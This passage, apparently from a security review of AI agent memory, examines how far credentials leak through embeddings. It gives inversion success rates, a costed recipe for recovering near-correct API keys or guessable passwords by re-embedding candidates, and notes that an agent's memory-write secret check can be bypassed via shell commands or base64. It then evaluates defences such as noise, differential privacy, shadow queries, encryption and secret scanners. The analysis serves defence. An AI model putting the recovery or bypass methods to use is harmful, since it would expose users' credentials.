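But a determined attacker could probably improve on 4%. The inverter for OpenAI's model was trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens and worked badly on short ones. Seputis and Langerak recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages with it. Morris and colleagues had reported 61%, but they used a separate inverter for short texts, which they never released. Someone after API keys could train their own inverter on short strings, using as many fake keys in the right format as they wanted to generate and embed.

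The zeros for GTR-base don't show that its embeddings protect passwords. On easy passwords, the inverter's output scored 37 out of 100 for overlap with the real tokens, so it often contained part of the password. Morris and colleagues had trained that inverter on 32-token passages, and it may have added text around each short password, which would rule out an exact match. Seputis and Langerak say the cause is unclear but suggest it may be the smaller training set.

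The study doesn't report character-by-character accuracy, which matters because an attacker could correct a guess that was nearly right. For OpenAI's model, the overlap scores for the three strengths were 36, 22 and 6, almost the same as the exact-match rates. Either the failed guesses had almost nothing in common with the real passwords, or the measure treated each password as a single unit and so gave no credit for partial matches.

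### Newer commercial models

OpenAI released ada-002 in 2022. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted vec2text to two newer models, text-embedding-3-small and mistral-embed, and kept GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, each 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a short memory record. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly.

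| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health prompts were questions people had asked a chatbot, not patient records, and Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to reconstruct. Once an inverter has recovered the topic, it can fill in much of such a sentence using patterns learned from English text, but those patterns don't help it reconstruct a random key. The study didn't test the inverter without the embedding, so it is unknown how much of the 47.4% came from predictable phrasing.

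The results for code are consistent with this, since code is less like the web prose the inverter was trained on. But the 6% to 10% rate on code may be too high an estimate for keys, because code snippets still contain familiar words and patterns. It could also be too low, because the heavy punctuation in code may explain some of the low scores, and many keys contain only letters and digits.

A more serious problem is that Elaasar and Lopes ignored capitalisation when counting exact matches. Capitalisation hardly matters in a question about symptoms, but it matters a great deal in a key. A random 40-character key made of letters and digits would contain about 33 or 34 letters on average. An attacker who knew every character but not which letters were capitals would still have between 9 and 17 billion possible keys to choose from. A real reconstruction would probably get many capitals right,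 but the published rates don't show how many.

An attacker might do better than these figures suggest. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and no wider search, which probably explains some of the gap between their 6% to 15% on GTR-base and the 92% that Morris and colleagues reported, although the test texts also differed. Training the attack on text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. GTR-base leaked least in every category, but one training run per model is too little to establish that newer embedding models leak more than older ones.

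### Do embeddings need the same protection as text?

Morris and colleagues conclude that companies should protect embeddings as they would raw text. Their strongest evidence is a test on clinical notes, in which vec2text recovered 89% of patients' full names, although it reconstructed only 26% of the notes exactly. Cyborg's *embedding inversion* makes the stronger claim that anyone with access to embeddings effectively has the original data. Cyborg sells an encrypted vector database, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

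A defender can argue that recovering names and diagnoses from embeddings does not show that credentials can be recovered, because a credential has to be exact. In one of the notes, the surname Arntson came out as Arpson, and a reader with other information about the hospital could still identify the patient. An API key with one wrong character does not work. Keys are also generated at random, so a language model cannot predict any part of them and the attacker has to extract all the information from the embedding. With 26 lowercase letters, 26 capitals and 10 digits to choose from, each character carries log₂ 62 ≈ 5.95 bits, so a 40-character key carries about 238 bits.

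An embedding has enough space for the key's bits but may not contain them. A list of 1,536 32-bit numbers occupies 49,152 bits, about 200 times as many as the key needs. However, developers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together, and two different payments keys mean the same thing. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for preserving the difference between them, though some trace of it may survive.

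There is some evidence that embeddings retain information about unfamiliar strings. Morris and colleagues found that vec2text could reconstruct words it had never seen in training, probably by assembling them from tokens it had seen. A key is also a new string made of familiar tokens. They also found that the corrector performed about as well when it started from random tokens as when it started from the inverter's guess, so the embedding itself must provide most of the guidance. In both cases, however, the target was ordinary text.

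DNA is a closer parallel to a long string without words. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) tested inversion on sequences of 10 to 100 letters, embedded by models built for genetics. DNA has four letters, so a sequence of 100 carries at most 200 bits, not far short of a 40-character key. The attack was strong against two of the three models, Evo 2 and NTv2. Against the third, DNABERT-2, reconstructions of 100-letter sequences scored only 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, which is better than chance but useless for exact recovery. Whether a wordless string can be recovered from its embedding therefore depends heavily on the model. These results may not carry over to credentials, because real genomes contain patterns that random keys lack and text embedding models are not built to preserve individual characters.

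### How accurate an inversion has to be

If an inverter gets each character of a 40-character key right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 40 right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. This supports the defender up to a point, because an attack with high per-character accuracy still gets about seven keys out of eight wrong.

But the attacker doesn't have to stop at the first reconstruction. If exactly two characters are wrong and the attacker doesn't know which, there are 780 ways to choose the two positions. Each of the two characters has 61 alternatives, so the number of candidates is

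780 × 61² = 2,902,380

The attacker can put each candidate into the reconstructed record, embed the result and keep the candidate whose embedding matches the stolen one. This search doesn't involve the payments service, which would block millions of failed logins. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of errors. The cost column assumes 70 tokens per record and uses the 2023 price quoted by Morris and colleagues, $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens.

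| Wrong characters | Chance at 95% accuracy | Candidates to check | Cost of embedding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 1 | almost nothing |
| 1 | 27% | 2,440 | 2 cents |
| 2 | 28% | 2.9 million | $20 |
| 3 | 19% | 2.2 billion | $16,000 |
| 4 | 9% | 1.3 trillion | $9 million |

An attacker who spends $20 could recover the key in about 68% of cases instead of 13%. With a freely available embedding model, the search requires only computing time. Elaasar and Lopes processed about 1,200 texts a second with GTR-base while also training the inverter. At that speed, 2.9 million candidates would take 40 minutes.

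The advantage disappears quickly at lower accuracy. At 90% accuracy per character, only 1.5% of keys are rebuilt exactly and 22% have at most two errors. At 80%, fewer than 1% have at most two errors. No published study gives a per-character figure for keys, and the results for hard passwords suggest that 95% is optimistic for existing tools.

Cyborg claims 99.38% "content reconstruction" on a production-like database. The phrase could refer to the share of characters recovered, similarity of meaning, or overlap of words. If it means characters recovered, and errors are independent, 78% of 40-character keys would be recovered exactly. Under the other two meanings, the figure would reveal little about keys. Another Cyborg page, *Vector Embeddings Are Not One-Way Hashes*, advertises a live attack that reconstructs passwords. A vendor's demonstration justifies a proper test but doesn't establish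 a success rate.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that character errors are independent. Language models produce tokens, and a token in a key may cover two or three characters, so one wrong token can spoil several neighbouring characters. A token of the wrong length can also shift the rest of the key. For the same average accuracy, clustered errors would leave more keys completely intact and make the damaged ones harder to repair.

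Checking guesses by re-embedding them has two weaknesses. First, the attacker must also have the rest of the record right, because "Payments API key for staging" and "Staging key for the payments API" have different embeddings even with the same key. Ten plausible wordings multiply the work by ten. Second, the correct key must match better than millions of near copies. If the operator has rounded the stored numbers, or the embedding service returns slightly different numbers each time, many candidates may match equally well. The attacker would then have a shortlist, which might still be short enough to try against the service the key is for.

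Many real keys begin with a fixed prefix that identifies the service, so the attacker already knows some of the characters. An inverter also assigns a probability to each token it produces, so the attacker can start by changing the least certain parts of the key. If the attacker knows the positions of two wrong characters, only 3,721 candidates remain.

### Guessing a password without an inverter

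A human-chosen password is at much greater risk, because the attacker can guess it instead of reconstructing it, which is the hardest part of inversion. Someone who has copied the toy store's embeddings can first find the records about logins by embedding a general question about logins and ranking the stolen vectors by similarity to it. An inverter might then recover the ordinary words of record 2, "Password for the orders database", leaving only the password unknown. The attacker can insert each of 10 million common passwords into that sentence and embed the results. At 20 tokens each and the 2023 price, this costs about $20. If "bluegate" is on the list and the rest of the wording is right, the embedding of the sentence containing it should match the stolen one.

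This attack relies on the same exact check as the search for missing characters, and no published experiment tests it in full. The password only has to be guessable, as many are, so the attack doesn't need a trained model that can recover it from the embedding. The attack is useless against a random key, because a list of 10 million entries covers a negligible fraction of the possible values.

An attacker who fails to recover the key could still learn from the rest of record 1 that Dana's company has a payments API, that a staging version exists, and that someone saved a key for it in the agent's memory. That would give the attacker a good reason to try the agent or the text database next.

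### The missing experiment

The evidence justifies treating embeddings of human-chosen passwords as sensitive. It also justifies caution with embeddings of long random keys, but it does not show that a stolen embedding is as useful as a stolen key. To test this directly, researchers would generate random keys in the formats that major services use, place them in the kinds of sentences that agents save, and embed these records with current commercial models. They would then try to recover the keys with vec2text, a zero-shot method, and an inverter trained on fake keys. They would need to use case-sensitive scoring and report how many characters were wrong as well as how many keys were recovered exactly.

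A much smaller experiment could settle part of the question first. Researchers could embed a record containing a 40-character key, then embed all 2,440 versions that differ from it in one character. If many of these embeddings are identical to the original at the precision vector stores use, even a perfect inverter could not identify the right key from the embedding alone. If they are all different, the embedding distinguishes the key from its nearest neighbours, and the remaining obstacle is finding a candidate that close to the key. Embedding the 2,440 versions would cost about two cents at the 2023 price.

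## The case for sanitising the embeddings

An operator can guard the text of an agent's memory closely and still lose track of its embeddings. Copies go into backups, to the company that hosts the search, and to contractors who analyse how people use the agent. Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* that vector search usually has no privacy protection, so the service that runs it can see the raw embeddings. Supporters of embedding sanitisation want to alter the embeddings before they leave the operator's control, so that a thief learns little from them but the search still finds the right records.

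Most of these methods are attractive for credentials because the operator treats every record the same way and doesn't need to know which ones contain a key. Noise or encryption therefore also covers an unusual password that a scanner might miss.

The argument assumes that the text is encrypted or stored elsewhere, because an attacker who can read the text column doesn't need the embeddings. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher et al., 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and found few defences that work on embeddings, and no mention of protecting the stored text that the embeddings correspond to. Sanitisation doesn't stop Priya either, because a search that still works for Dana also works for her. It mainly protects against an attacker who has only the embeddings, though some methods also protect against a hosting company that watches the queries.

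### Adding random noise

The simplest method adds a small random amount to every number in the embedding. If v is the original embedding, the operator stores

ṽ = v + σz

where each entry of z comes from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the amount of noise.

Noise can hurt an attacker much more than it hurts the search. An embedding from GTR-base has 768 numbers and a length of 1. With σ = 0.01, the noise has a length of about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, more than a quarter of the length of the embedding itself. An inverter works from all 768 numbers, so it is exposed to all of this error. The search needs only the similarity to a query q:

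q · ṽ = q · v + σ(q · z)

Because q has length 1, q · z is a single draw from the same normal distribution, so the score typically moves by about 0.01. (Cosine similarity also divides by the length of ṽ, but the noise lengthens every record by about the same amount.) Only records with nearly equal scores are likely to swap ranks. In the toy store, the payments key and the timeout note score 0.96 and 0.94 for Dana's question. This noise would swap them about one time in 20, but with k = 2 her agent would receive both either way.

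Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, measured this trade-off on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, using vec2text as the attack. In the table, word overlap is how closely the reconstruction's words match the original's, and phrase overlap also requires the words to be in the right order. Search quality is NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. All three measures range from 0 to 1.

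| Noise (σ) | Word overlap | Phrase overlap | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.243 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.242 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.230 |
| 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.206 |

With noise at σ = 0.01, search quality fell by about 5% and phrase overlap by 94%. Phrase overlap is the better guide to credential leakage because an attacker has to recover a credential exactly. However, the attack model was trained on clean embeddings, and one trained on noisy embeddings might do better.

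Noise also makes it harder for an attacker to check guesses by embedding them. Suppose that changing one character of a key moves the record's embedding by a distance of 0.02, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.9998. With σ = 0.01, a key with one wrong character has a 16% chance of matching the stolen embedding better than the right key does. A 40-character key has 2,440 such variants, so on average about 390 of them would match better than the right key. This is probably the best argument for using noise to protect credentials, because noise hides the finest details first and a random key consists entirely of such details. But the distance of 0.02 is an assumption. If changing one character moved the embedding by 0.14 (a similarity of 0.99), the same amount of noise would almost never hide the difference.

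### What differential privacy guarantees

A test against vec2text can't rule out a better attack. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what any attacker can learn from the altered embedding. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, use the local version, in which the data owner adds the randomness before sharing anything. A random procedure M satisfies it if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set O of possible outputs,

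Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. If ε = 0.1, any output is at most about 1.11 times as likely for one input as for another, so an attacker who sees the output learns almost nothing about which input produced it.

This is too strict for search because it would make a record about release notes nearly indistinguishable from one about a payments key. Tsai and colleagues therefore use metric differential privacy, which replaces e^ε with e^(ε·d(x, x′)), where d is the distance between the two embeddings. Only similar texts must then stay hard to tell apart. The standard method is the generalised Laplace mechanism, which adds noise z with a probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖).

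In principle, this suits credentials very well. If two records differ only in the key and their embeddings are 0.02 apart, then with ε = 10 the limit is e^0.2 ≈ 1.22, so even an attacker who had narrowed the key down to two candidates would learn very little. For unrelated texts at a distance of 1, the limit is e^10 ≈ 22,000, so a search can still distinguish topics.

The guarantee requires a great deal of noise. For an embedding of n numbers, the average length of the noise is n/ε, which is about 77 when n = 768 and ε = 10. Adding that much noise to an embedding of length 1 would make the search useless. Reducing the noise to the length of 0.28 in the Gaussian example would take an ε of about 2,770, and the limit for the two keys would then be e^55, which is too high to guarantee anything. Typical noise would reveal much less than this worst case, but the operator would then be relying on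 typical noise instead of a proof.

### Aiming the noise at sensitive words

The Gaussian and Laplace methods spread noise evenly, including over numbers that may have little to do with the secret. SPARSE, which Tsai and colleagues propose, aims to concentrate the noise on the numbers most affected by the sensitive words. The data owner first lists the words to protect, such as names or diseases. SPARSE collects sentences containing those words and makes a copy of each without them. It then trains a classifier to tell the embeddings of the two versions apart while using as few of the embedding's numbers as possible. This produces a mask, a list of weights m₁ to mₙ that are high for the most affected numbers.

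The noise z then has a density proportional to

exp(−ε √(z₁²/m₁ + z₂²/m₂ + … + zₙ²/mₙ))

A large weight on a position makes large noise there more likely. SPARSE rescales the weights to average 1, which keeps the overall amount of noise comparable, and adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. In the toy store, a mask for words about access would give the most weight to the first number. Record 1 might change from (0.80, 0.60, 0) to (0.35, 0.62, 0.01), which still looks like a record about payments but no longer reveals much about a login.

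The study covered six benchmark datasets, a collection of personal information and a set of clinical notes. The researchers retrained its main attack, vec2text, on each defence's altered embeddings, which made the test harder than one using a model trained on clean embeddings. They measured leakage as the share of sensitive words that appeared in the reconstruction. The table shows results for the three datasets that test search, at ε = 10, with search quality (NDCG@10) multiplied by 100. "Even noise" is the Laplace mechanism.

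| Dataset | Leakage: no defence | Even noise | SPARSE | Search quality: no defence | Even noise | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions (FIQA) | 77% | 35% | 32% | 33.6 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| Questions from Quora | 89% | 57% | 34% | 84.0 | 70.0 | 82.2 |
| Medical documents (NFCorpus) | 88% | 30% | 12% | 31.6 | 27.3 | 29.6 |

SPARSE beat evenly spread noise on both privacy and search quality in all three datasets. On Quora, it cut leakage by more than half while search quality fell by less than two points. On the financial questions, search quality fell by 30% and about a third of the sensitive words still leaked. Raising ε to 20 restored most of the search quality there (32.7) but increased leakage to 53%.

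These search scores are much too good for noise 77 times as long as the embedding. Either the study's embeddings must have been on a larger scale or the noise must have been smaller than the formula gives, so an operator can't apply the study's ε = 10 to embeddings of length 1.

In the clinical notes, SPARSE reduced leakage of disease names from 70% to 18% and of patients' sex from 88% to 28%. Guessing between "male" and "female" would be right about half the time, so the 28% shows a weakness of the measure. It covers only what one attack printed, and the embedding may still contain more.

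Tsai and colleagues also argue that sanitising embeddings preserves more of their usefulness than removing sensitive words from the text. Replacing personal details with asterisks reduced search quality on the financial questions from 33.6 to 21.2, while SPARSE with ε = 20 reduced it only to 32.7. They divide the fall in leakage by the fall in usefulness and get ratios of 23 to 26 for SPARSE, against 4 to 6 for three methods of removing or replacing words. But at this setting SPARSE only reduced leakage on the financial questions from 77% to 53%, while the researchers assumed that removal left none. With ε = 10, SPARSE's ratio, calculated from their figures, is about 4.5 on both datasets, no better than removal. The comparison also concerns words such as names, which people often search for. Few people search a memory by the characters of an API key, so removing a key should reduce search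 quality much less.

The published results cover named entities, places, age, sex, diseases and symptoms, but not credentials, so it is unclear how well the method would work for them. SPARSE learns from words that recur across sentences, but a key may appear in only one record. An operator could train the mask on thousands of fake keys, but the mask would then pick out the numbers in the embedding that change when a key is present, which may not be the ones that distinguish one key from another. The noise would also fall on the numbers that show a record is about keys, which the search needs to answer Dana's question about which key to use.

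The formal guarantee has a similar gap. SPARSE satisfies metric differential privacy, but with a distance that depends on the mask. Where the mask is close to zero, the protection can be up to 1,000 times weaker than with evenly spread noise. If the mask misses the numbers that carry a key's characters, SPARSE guarantees very little protection for the key.

### Storing questions instead of the record

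SHAQ, by Feng and colleagues, instead changes the text that the operator embeds. A language model reads each record and writes ten varied questions or search phrases that should retrieve it, called shadow queries. The operator stores the embeddings of these queries, in shuffled order, in place of the record's own embedding, and keeps a separate table linking each one to its record. The system matches a user's question to the nearest shadow query, then uses the table to find the record's text.

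For record 1, the model might write "How do I log in to the payments API on staging?" and "Is there a test key for payments?" Neither question contains the key, so an attacker who inverted both embeddings perfectly still wouldn't recover it. This is a clear advantage over noise, which only blurs whatever the embedding reveals about the key.

The researchers tested SHAQ on ten public search collections, each with 100 queries and about 3,200 to 10,000 documents. They cut every document to 32 tokens, the length their vec2text model could handle. For the attack, they sampled 100 embeddings per collection and compared each reconstruction with the original document. The table averages their results over the ten collections. The noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.01, which they chose because it degraded the search results about as much as SHAQ did in a preliminary test.

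| Defence | Word overlap | Phrase overlap | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.431 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.429 |
| SHAQ | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.415 |

SHAQ protected the documents best in every collection, but its effect on search varied more than the effect of adding noise. The search score fell from 0.412 to 0.337 on ArguAna, where the task is to find counterarguments, and rose from 0.243 to 0.281 on SciFact. With full-length SciFact abstracts, it rose from 0.592 to 0.649, probably because the model had more material for its questions. Feng and colleagues could not test the attack on full-length documents.

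The shadow queries had an average word overlap of 0.28 with their documents, almost the same as the attacker's 0.27. This suggests that vec2text was still inverting the embeddings quite well, and that the protection came from how little of the document each question contained. For a credential, the protection therefore depends on whether any question contains the key. All ten questions together covered between 48% and 80% of a document's tokens, depending on the collection, so an attacker who can gather a record's questions could recover more of it than from a single question.

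Feng and colleagues did not test credentials. They prompted the model for diverse queries that would retrieve the document, and did not tell it to leave anything out. In their printed example, the questions copy the name of a cell line, 5TGM1, exactly from the abstract. A model that copies "5TGM1" could also copy "demo-key-7Q4X92LM". Telling the model never to include credentials would reduce this risk, but the operator would have to trust it to recognise them, and would lose the advantage of not having to find the secrets first.

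SHAQ also stores ten embeddings for every record, and a language model has to read each full record, including the key, before the operator can store it. Feng and colleagues used a model with 32 billion parameters. For a fixed set of documents this is a single large job, but an agent's memory grows every day, and each new record needs the same processing. Top-k retrieval also needs some adjustment, because with k = 2 the two nearest questions may both belong to record 1, and Dana's agent would then get one record instead of two.

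### Secret transforms

Noise and shadow queries both change the search results. An operator can avoid this by multiplying every embedding and every query by the same secret orthogonal matrix R, a grid of numbers that rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them. For such a matrix, RᵀR is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so

(Rq) · (Rv) = qᵀRᵀRv = qᵀv = q · v

The rotation doesn't change any of the similarities, so every search result stays the same. In the toy store, one possible rotation turns record 1 from (0.80, 0.60, 0) into (0, 1, 0) and Dana's question from (0.60, 0.80, 0) into (−0.28, 0.96, 0). Their similarity is still 0.96.

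The method is meant to stop an attacker who has the stolen embeddings and can use the embedding model, but does not have R. An inverter trained on ordinary embeddings would reconstruct the rotated record 1 as a text purely about payments. The attacker also can't check a guess against the stolen embeddings, because rotating the guess's embedding requires R. The method needs no extra storage, and rotating a query of 768 numbers takes about 590,000 multiplications, which is negligible on a modern computer. But the algebra only proves that the search works, not that the text is protected. Rotation preserves the similarity between every pair of stored records, so the attacker can still see which ones resemble each other, and someone who knows the text of some records may be able to work out R.

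A simpler transform multiplies every embedding by a secret number. Feng and colleagues consider this no defence, because an attacker can divide each embedding by its length. If the original had length 1, this restores it exactly.

More serious schemes combine secret scaling with bounded noise. *More Than You Expect!* (2026), a study of attacks on encrypted vector search, writes the altered embedding as

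x̃ = sx + η, with η = (sβ/4) · u^(1/d) · g/‖g‖

Here g/‖g‖ is a random direction, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and d is the embedding's dimension. The noise is at most sβ/4 long, so β controls the balance between privacy and accuracy.

*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPRISE, a scheme that allows more noise in stored embeddings (up to 3sβ/8) than in queries (up to sβ/8). Apart from the scaling by s, the distance between a query and a record can change by at most sβ/2. If record A was closer to the query than record B by more than β, it stays closer after encryption, because the noise can add at most sβ/2 to A's distance and subtract at most sβ/2 from B's. The noise on two stored records can total up to 3sβ/4, so the scheme does not give the same guarantee for distances between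 stored records. This is meant to stop the host from working out which records are alike.

Ye and colleagues assume a host that runs the search correctly but tries to learn what it can. The user encrypts the source files, so the host can't read them, and stores them beside the encrypted embeddings. The user also adds differentially private noise to each query so that the host can't easily recognise repeated questions. The user generates the noise on the stored embeddings with a second secret key, and can later subtract that noise to recover the original embeddings.

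### Searching encrypted embeddings

With stronger encryption, the host can search without seeing even approximate embeddings. The operator encrypts the embeddings and the query and keeps the key. The host can compute an encrypted similarity score from each encrypted embedding and the encrypted query, but it can't decrypt any of them. The operator decrypts the scores, picks the best records and requests their text. Someone who steals the host's copy of the embeddings gets numbers that look random, so an inverter can't recover the text from them.

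Kermarrec and colleagues compared four schemes with ordinary search on the same hardware, using passages from a public collection of web text. One of them, SAP, is a scale-and-perturb scheme like those described above. The other three fully encrypt the query and protect information that the search would otherwise reveal, even after many queries. Two of these, EMVP and BNTM, save time by searching only some clusters of similar records.

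| Scheme | What the host can still learn | Cost compared with ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | Which stored records are similar to each other | About the same speed |
| EMVP | Which clusters each query searches | 4 times slower |
| BNTM | Which clusters each query searches, but the operator can detect false results | 22 times slower |
| Tiptoe | Neither the query nor the clusters it searches | 190 times slower |

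Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows general calculations on encrypted data, can also work at a large scale. In *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026) searched 1.39 billion image embeddings in about six seconds per query, with the correct answer in the top ten 90% of the time. A faster setting took about 1.8 seconds and found it 78% of the time. But their stated aim is to hide the query from the server, which doesn't by itself protect a stolen copy of the store.

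### The price in search quality

Critics of sanitisation say that protection strong enough to be useful makes search worse. CAPRISE guarantees the right order for two records only if their distances from the query differ by more than β, so a search may have to fetch many more than ten candidates to be sure of including the true top 10. *MESS* (2026), which proposes another private search system, reports a similar problem after randomly flipping bits in compressed embeddings. Its search found only 57% of the true nearest neighbours with 1,500 candidates on SIFT, a standard set of image features, and 70% with 700 candidates on another collection, LAION.

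Defenders can answer that fetching extra candidates adds little overhead. With CAPRISE, for example, the operator could fetch 500, remove the noise with the secret key, rank them again and keep the best 10. At 768 numbers of four bytes each, the embeddings of 500 candidates take up about 1.5 megabytes. The operator must narrow the list before passing it to the language model, because hundreds of records would expose far more credentials than an ordinary search. *MESS* spreads the search over several differently perturbed indexes, so a record pushed down the ranking in one may still rank highly in another.

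Operators can also use less noise to keep search more accurate. SAP matched the speed of ordinary search while finding 90% of the true nearest neighbours, although Kermarrec and colleagues point out that raising β, which adds noise for more privacy, lowers that share.

Full encryption avoids this trade-off if the operator can accept slower searches. EMVP answered 12 queries a second over 8.8 million passages on a single server, again finding 90% of the nearest neighbours. A typical agent's memory is far smaller, and a language model often takes several seconds to answer, so the user might not notice the delay. For a memory of a few thousand records, the harm to search is a weak objection to encryption, though still a serious one to heavy noise. The operator's software must still hold the decryption key, and a thief who steals both the key and a backup can recover every embedding.

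## The case for finding and removing stored secrets

Deleting a credential from an agent's memory protects it from all three attackers. Priya can't retrieve a key that no record contains, someone with a stolen database login can't read it, and an embedding computed from the cleaned text contains no information about it. Sanitising the embeddings doesn't protect against all three, because it leaves the stored text unchanged. But before deleting a credential, the operator has to find it among thousands of mostly harmless notes.

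### Checking text before the agent stores it

The best time to look for credentials is when the agent writes a record, before they are embedded or backed up. A write-time scanner reads each new record and either stores it unchanged, redacts it by removing or replacing the credential, or blocks it entirely.

Most scanners start with patterns. Many services issue keys in a fixed format, which a developer can describe with a rule called a regular expression, or regex. For Dana's key, the rule might be "demo-key-" followed by eight capital letters or digits. No such rule exists for Omar's password, because "bluegate" has no fixed format. A scanner can look for the word "password" followed by a colon, but people write passwords in many other ways. Apiiro found that scanners miss passwords typed directly into commands.

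OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, hosts an open-source scanner for agents. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that, on a benchmark of 40 attacks and 15 harmless cases, the scanner caught 37 attacks and raised no false alarms, with a median time of 59 microseconds. Most of the attacks tested things other than sensitive data, such as planted instructions. The scanner caught 83% of the sensitive-data cases and missed two, which implies it caught 10 of 12.

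Both misses were API tokens slightly longer than the scanner's patterns allow. The GitHub token had 37 characters after its prefix, where the pattern requires 36, and the Google key had 38 characters, where the pattern requires 35. The scanner must also be checking that the GitHub token ends after 36 characters, because otherwise it would have matched the first 36 of the 37. Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, told Help Net Security that she chose fixed lengths to avoid false alarms on random strings, and that the patterns go out of date when a provider lengthens its tokens. She plans looser patterns for a later version.

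The benchmark is too small to show how the scanner would perform on a real memory. Finding 10 of 12 secrets is consistent with a true detection rate from about 52% to 98%. Raising no alarms on 15 harmless texts is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 18%, which would mean 1,800 false alarms in a store of 10,000 harmless records.

A scanner also has to receive the text in a readable form. NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys it sees* describes a check in NemoClaw, its software for running agents in a restricted environment. When an agent uses its editing tool on a memory file, NemoClaw compares the new text with 14 secret patterns. If one matches, NemoClaw blocks the write and returns an error that lists the pattern. According to NVIDIA's documentation, an agent bypasses the check if it saves a note with a shell command instead of the editing tool, and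 the patterns don't match a secret in base64 or hexadecimal, two common ways of rewriting data as plain characters. Both can happen without an attacker, because coding agents run shell commands constantly and configuration files often contain base64.

Vectorize, whose chief executive found credentials in his own agents' memories, sells a product that covers the second gap. According to Hindsight's *Memory Defense Overview*, the product first decodes any base64, then looks for the token formats of particular providers, and then uses a language model to find credentials in ordinary sentences. Further checks cover general credential and personal-data patterns, planted instructions and records of unusual size. Only the language model is likely to recognise "bluegate" as a credential in a sentence such as "Omar says the orders database opens with bluegate". That check comes only with the paid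 edition, while the free edition matches 44 key patterns. The overview gives no detection rates for either edition, and using the language-model check means sending the text, including any credential in it, to one more model.

### Strings that look random

Scanners also look for strings that are too random to be ordinary writing, which can reveal a key whose format nobody has described. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. If a string contains different characters with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

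H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A string has higher entropy when it uses many different characters about equally often. Dana's key, "demo-key-7Q4X92LM", has 17 characters, of which only "e" and the hyphen occur twice, and its entropy is 3.85 bits per character. The entropy of Omar's "bluegate" is 2.75 bits per character.

Gitleaks, a popular code scanner, uses a cutoff of 3.5 for secrets without a known format, according to *Rare Not Random*, an essay by its creator, Zachary Rice. The cutoff would catch Dana's key but miss Omar's password. It misses every password of 11 characters or fewer, however random, because a string of n characters can't score above log₂ n, which is 3.46 for 11 characters.

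Rice instead proposes measuring how unfamiliar a string is. Language models split text into tokens, giving common words their own token and breaking rare strings into many short pieces. Rice divides the number of characters by the number of tokens, calls the result token efficiency, and treats anything below 2.5 as a likely secret. A 24-character string in the style of a GitHub token splits into 22 tokens, for an efficiency of 1.1. The method also catches the weak password "mcjrx4", which has an efficiency of 1.5, although its entropy is only 2.58.

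Rice tested both measures on CredData, a collection of real secrets and lookalikes from public code. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets the method found. The word filter discards any string that contains more than one common word of at least four letters. The last row shows Betterleaks, his new scanner, which combines token efficiency with patterns and a low entropy cutoff.

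| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 21.1% | 70.4% |
| Token efficiency | 57.3% | 98.6% |
| Entropy with word filter | 76.6% | 67.1% |
| Token efficiency with word filter | 80.4% | 95.8% |
| Betterleaks as a whole | 91.3% | 87.3% |

The first four rows overstate what a scanner could find, because Rice gave those methods strings that the dataset had already located. Betterleaks had to find the strings itself, which probably explains much of its lower recall. Cankurt points out in *Betterleaks* that the 98.6% is Rice's own figure, not the result of an independent test. Rice says he could not get CredData's official scoring program to work and wrote a replacement with an AI model's help.

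Token efficiency doesn't catch Omar's password either. If the tokenizer splits it into "blue" and "gate", its efficiency is 4, well above the cutoff, and the word filter would also discard it. Rice acknowledges that the method misses passwords made of ordinary words, especially passphrases. These are also the passwords an attacker could most easily guess from a stolen embedding.

### Code, chats and bug reports

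Most tests of secret scanners use code, while an agent's memory mixes sentences with commands, error messages and pieces of files. Bug reports are a closer match. *IssueGuard* (2026) describes a tool that warns people before they post a secret in a GitHub issue. In its evaluation, pattern matching alone found every secret, but only 6.8% of its alarms were correct, which is about 14 false alarms for each real secret. Recall may have been perfect only because the researchers used similar patterns to collect the test cases. When CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code, checked the matches, precision rose to 92.5% and recall fell to 92.9%.

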